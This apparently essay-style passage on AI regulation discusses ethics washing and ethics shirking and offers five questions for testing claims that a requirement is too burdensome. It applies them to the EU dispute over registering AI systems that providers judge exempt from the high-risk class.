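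People outside the firm bear much of the harm and often can't give evidence about it. An applicant rejected by a hiring system may not even know that the employer used one. The benefits of a requirement are also hard to see when it works, because a prevented harm leaves almost no trace. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. The cost of a review, however, appears in a company's accounts, so a survey of companies will tend to make requirements look worse than they are.

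A framework that takes no effort to follow may also change nothing. Morley and colleagues use two terms from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a co-author of their paper. "Ethics bluewashing", usually called ethics washing, means making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is. "Ethics shirking" means doing less and less ethical work in a particular context because one mistakenly thinks it achieves little there.

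A framework that never changes a model, delays a launch or loses a sale is ideal for ethics washing, because a company can advertise it without giving anything up. One engineer admitted to Metcalf and colleagues that sometimes "the appearance of effort matters more than results". But an expensive framework doesn't necessarily work, because a company can also spend heavily on symbolic compliance.

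Dropping a task is shirking only if the team is mistaken in thinking the task isn't worth doing. It is sensible to drop a worthless task. But a team that stops testing for wheelchair users because they hardly affect the overall miss rate is shirking, since the test matters a great deal to those users. The two decisions can feel the same to the team, which can tell them apart by finding out what the task achieves before dropping it.

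Morley and colleagues warn that ethics washing and ethics shirking will remain risks as long as developers lack practical guidance. Shortening a framework by replacing a specific test with a vague principle can make this worse. The framework looks less burdensome, but developers are less sure what to do and outsiders have less to check.

Metcalf and colleagues also describe how companies can avoid difficult requirements by defining ethical work narrowly. The people they interviewed tended to look for work that fell between existing departments and that the company could do but wasn't yet doing. They also felt pressure to choose practices that wouldn't reduce profits. A framework built this way would never seem infeasible to a company, but it would leave out any harm that was expensive to prevent.

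### Five questions and a disputed register

A regulator or manager who hears that a requirement is too burdensome could ask:

1. Who measured the cost, and how much of the work would the company do anyway?
2. Does the company lack a method, money or fair competition, or does it simply not want to comply?
3. Who could be harmed without the requirement, and has anyone asked them about it?
4. Would a lighter version lead to the same decisions?
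5. Will anyone check afterwards whether the change did any damage?

The EU's dispute over registration is a good test case. The European Commission had wanted to end registration for systems that providers judge exempt from the high-risk class, such as hiring software that only does preparatory work. It argued that these systems pose no significant risk, so registration would be a "disproportionate compliance burden" (reproduced in Fernández Hernández, 2025, *Modificacion del RIA*). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, similarly described the proposal as a relief for "a vast number of businesses".

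The European Commission itself expected the proposal to save only €150,000 a year in total, and the proposal's opponents put the saving at about €100 per company. Together these figures imply only about 1,500 companies a year, although the Commission may have underestimated the number. Providers would still have had to document why their system was exempt, so the proposal removed only the last and easiest step.

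As for the second question, any company can fill in a short form, almost any company can spare €100, and the duty applies to its competitors too. So companies may just prefer not to register, perhaps because they think registration isn't worth even €100. That objection would be reasonable if the systems were certain to be low-risk, but the provider itself decides that they are, and the register exists partly so that others can question that decision. The Commission's argument assumed that the systems were low-risk, which is what the register would help people check.

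Wrongly exempting a system puts the people it judges, such as job applicants, at risk. If the register led the authorities to one hiring tool a year that would otherwise wrongly reject 20,000 people, companies would pay €7.50 for each person spared. The government would also have to pay to run the database. Nobody knows how many such tools the register will help find each year, if any.

Registration could be made easier without being abolished. In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, Skiotytė distinguishes administrative simplification from changes to safeguards. Shortening the registration form is mostly simplification, but deleting the entry removes a safeguard, because an authority can't ask for the documents on a system it doesn't know about. According to Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection bodies argued that ending registration would undermine accountability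 and public trust. Lawmakers then chose the shorter form, as Paul, Weiss reports in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

Judging by these answers, the burden was a good reason to shorten the form but not to abolish it. Nobody can answer the fifth question yet, because the database isn't running. After it has run for a year or two, the authorities could publish how many entries they questioned and how many of the systems in those entries turned out to be high-risk. If they never look at the entries, companies will have a much better case that even €100 is too much.
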